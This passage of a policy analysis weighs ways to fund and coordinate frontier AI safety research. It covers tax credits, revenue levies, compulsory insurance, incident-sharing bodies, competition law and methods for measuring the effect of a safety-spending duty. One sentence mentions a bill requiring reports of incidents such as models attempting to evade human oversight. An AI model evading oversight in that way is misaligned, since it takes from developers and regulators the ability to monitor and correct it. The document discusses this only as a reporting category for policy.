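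In Haykel's example, a company has $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying research. He treats its $10 million benefit as income exempt from tax, which saves the company $2.1 million at the 21 percent federal rate. That is about 5 cents for each dollar of research, compared with 25 cents if the full $10 million came off the tax bill.

The requirement to exceed last year's spending is meant to stop companies from claiming for work they would do anyway, but it fails if the credit covers all their spending. Suppose each of the five developers adds only 0.1 units. Together they spend 30.5 units and receive a credit of about 7.6, so the government pays about 15 times the 0.5 units of research it has gained. A credit on the increase alone would cost the government about 0.1 units.

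Either version would repeat a problem from the experiment modelled on the Paris climate agreement, because spending more this year raises the baseline for next year. A developer could earn more credit by alternating large and small budgets. A fixed baseline from before the credit existed would remove that incentive, but most developers would soon exceed it through ordinary growth.

The list of qualifying research is also broad. It includes privacy, fairness and human–AI collaboration as well as alignment, and companies would do some of this anyway to improve their products. An advantage of a credit is that it compels no one, so developers have no required minimum to cut back to. Haykel suggests making it refundable or tradable for companies that make losses and owe no tax. A later blueprint for federal law from the same group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), centres on minimum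 safety standards, independent assurance and government access to information about developers' internal models.

### Levies and compulsory insurance

Several US politicians want to tax AI companies, but not mainly to fund shared safety research. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax that would give the public shares in AI companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax them partly on their data centres' energy use and invest the money in workers (Fortune, 2026). Sanders's tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales (The Next Web, 2026).

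Faivre and Cen argue for a levy on AI companies to fund standards, incident-reporting systems and evaluation tools that everyone uses. They argue that no company will fully fund these itself and that annual government budgets are unreliable. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works on AI testing, was due to receive up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. A levy of 0.1 percent of revenue on five companies with revenues of $20 billion each would raise $100 million.

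Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority through a special budget procedure, while most regulation may need 60 votes in the Senate. But unless the law reserves the money for safety, a later government could spend it on something else. Even if the money is reserved, Congress could respond by cutting the centre's ordinary budget, so that the levy displaces public money.

Compulsory insurance would raise money for research less directly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends requiring cover only for catastrophic risks and encouraging a specialised insurer, ideally the kind of mutual described earlier. A mutual would have reason to fund safety research because it pays for every member's accidents. The article also recommends barring a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it alone owns, because the risk and the savings would then stay inside one company.

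Insurance can make companies less careful, and Cristian Trout's article acknowledges that some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Frontier AI has no long record of catastrophic losses from which to calculate premiums. Insurers also have little reason to prevent losses above the most they would have to pay, so the worst disasters might get too little attention. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which gives him a stake in the idea as well as expertise.

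### Compulsory membership and competition law

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to tell the US Commerce Department within seven days about certain dangerous incidents, including attempts by models to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. A draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would require both incident reports and independent safety audits, Semafor reported.

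Developers could instead be required to join an incident-sharing body, so that the information goes directly to other developers. To discourage members from reading others' reports without contributing their own, the body could set a minimum standard of reporting and let auditors compare a sample of each member's internal records with its reports. It should not set a quota of incidents, because a careful company may have fewer to report and a quota would reward reporting trivial ones.

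A standards body with compulsory membership would need protection from its largest members, which can afford more delegates and may favour tests that their own models pass easily or that small rivals can't afford. Equal votes for companies, seats for independent researchers and public funding for small members would help. Only requiring companies to send staff wouldn't provide this protection, since the largest companies would meet that requirement most easily.

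Competition law complicates arrangements between rivals. If five developers agreed to move a third of their research away from capabilities, a competition authority might treat this as an agreement to compete less. A legal minimum makes such an agreement unnecessary, because each developer decides on its own how to comply. In the US, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harms, and limits damages if the venture has notified the government.

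Sharing incident reports would still need limits, because rivals might learn from them when a developer plans to release a model or what an unreleased model can do. Neutral staff could remove commercial details before passing on the technical cause, as long as they keep enough detail for another developer to fix the same fault.

Secrecy also matters between countries. Foreign developers can use published safety methods without paying anything, although a safer foreign model may benefit everyone. If a duty takes compute away from capability research, opponents will say it helps China catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates the US lead in capability at about four to eight months, but thinks China would take roughly a year to close it if US progress stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. These estimates concern far stricter measures than a 5 percent floor,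 which would delay US developers much less.

### A law that can reveal its own effect

Research on India's spending rule was limited because few companies had published comparable figures before it began. An AI law could avoid this problem by requiring developers to report their spending, compute and staff time on shared safety work for several past years. Past records are harder to adjust than future plans. The law should also rule out using these figures to set a company's own minimum contribution, since companies would otherwise have a reason to understate them. The reports should include work outside the duty, such as standards drafting and informal warnings, because developers may cut that work first.

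A regulator could test the duty's effect by introducing it at different times for different developers, but there are too few frontier developers for this to provide strong evidence. If the regulator randomly picks two of five to start a year early, there are ten possible pairs. The strongest possible result is that the chosen pair increases its contributions more than any other pair, and there is a one in ten chance of this even if the duty has no effect.

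Developers also respond to one another. Suppose the first two to start add 3 units in total, and the other three cut back by 2 in total because more research is now available to them. Comparing the groups would suggest a gain of 5 units, but the overall total would have risen by only 1. Developers that start early would also bear a cost that their rivals avoid, so the gap between starting dates should be short.

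A common fund could stagger its funding by research topic instead of by company. It might divide 40 topics into similar pairs, pick one from each pair at random for early funding, and track what developers spend on both topics. If developers cut their own work on the funded topics, the fund is displacing it. They could move that money to the other topics, so the regulator would also have to track total spending.

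Comparing companies just above and just below a size threshold, as researchers did in India, works best when the duty covers many firms, including those that build products on other companies' models. A sudden jump in the duty at the threshold would make its effect easier to see, but would also encourage companies to stay below the threshold. The gradual schedule described earlier is fairer but harder to study. Basing a company's status on its average size over the previous three years would make last-minute avoidance harder.

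Spending figures don't measure research quality, so independent experts should grade a random sample of the research from before and after the law. They shouldn't be told a study's date, its developer or whether it counted towards the floor, although specialists will sometimes guess. The sample must include unpublished work. Suppose a lab completes 20 studies a year and publishes the best ten, which average 7 out of 10, while the other ten average 3. If a law makes it publish all 20, the average grade of its published research falls to 5 even though the research hasn't changed. Experts with access to the unpublished studies wouldn't mistake this for a decline in quality. They could grade the same studies again two years later, when it would be clearer which ones other developers had used.
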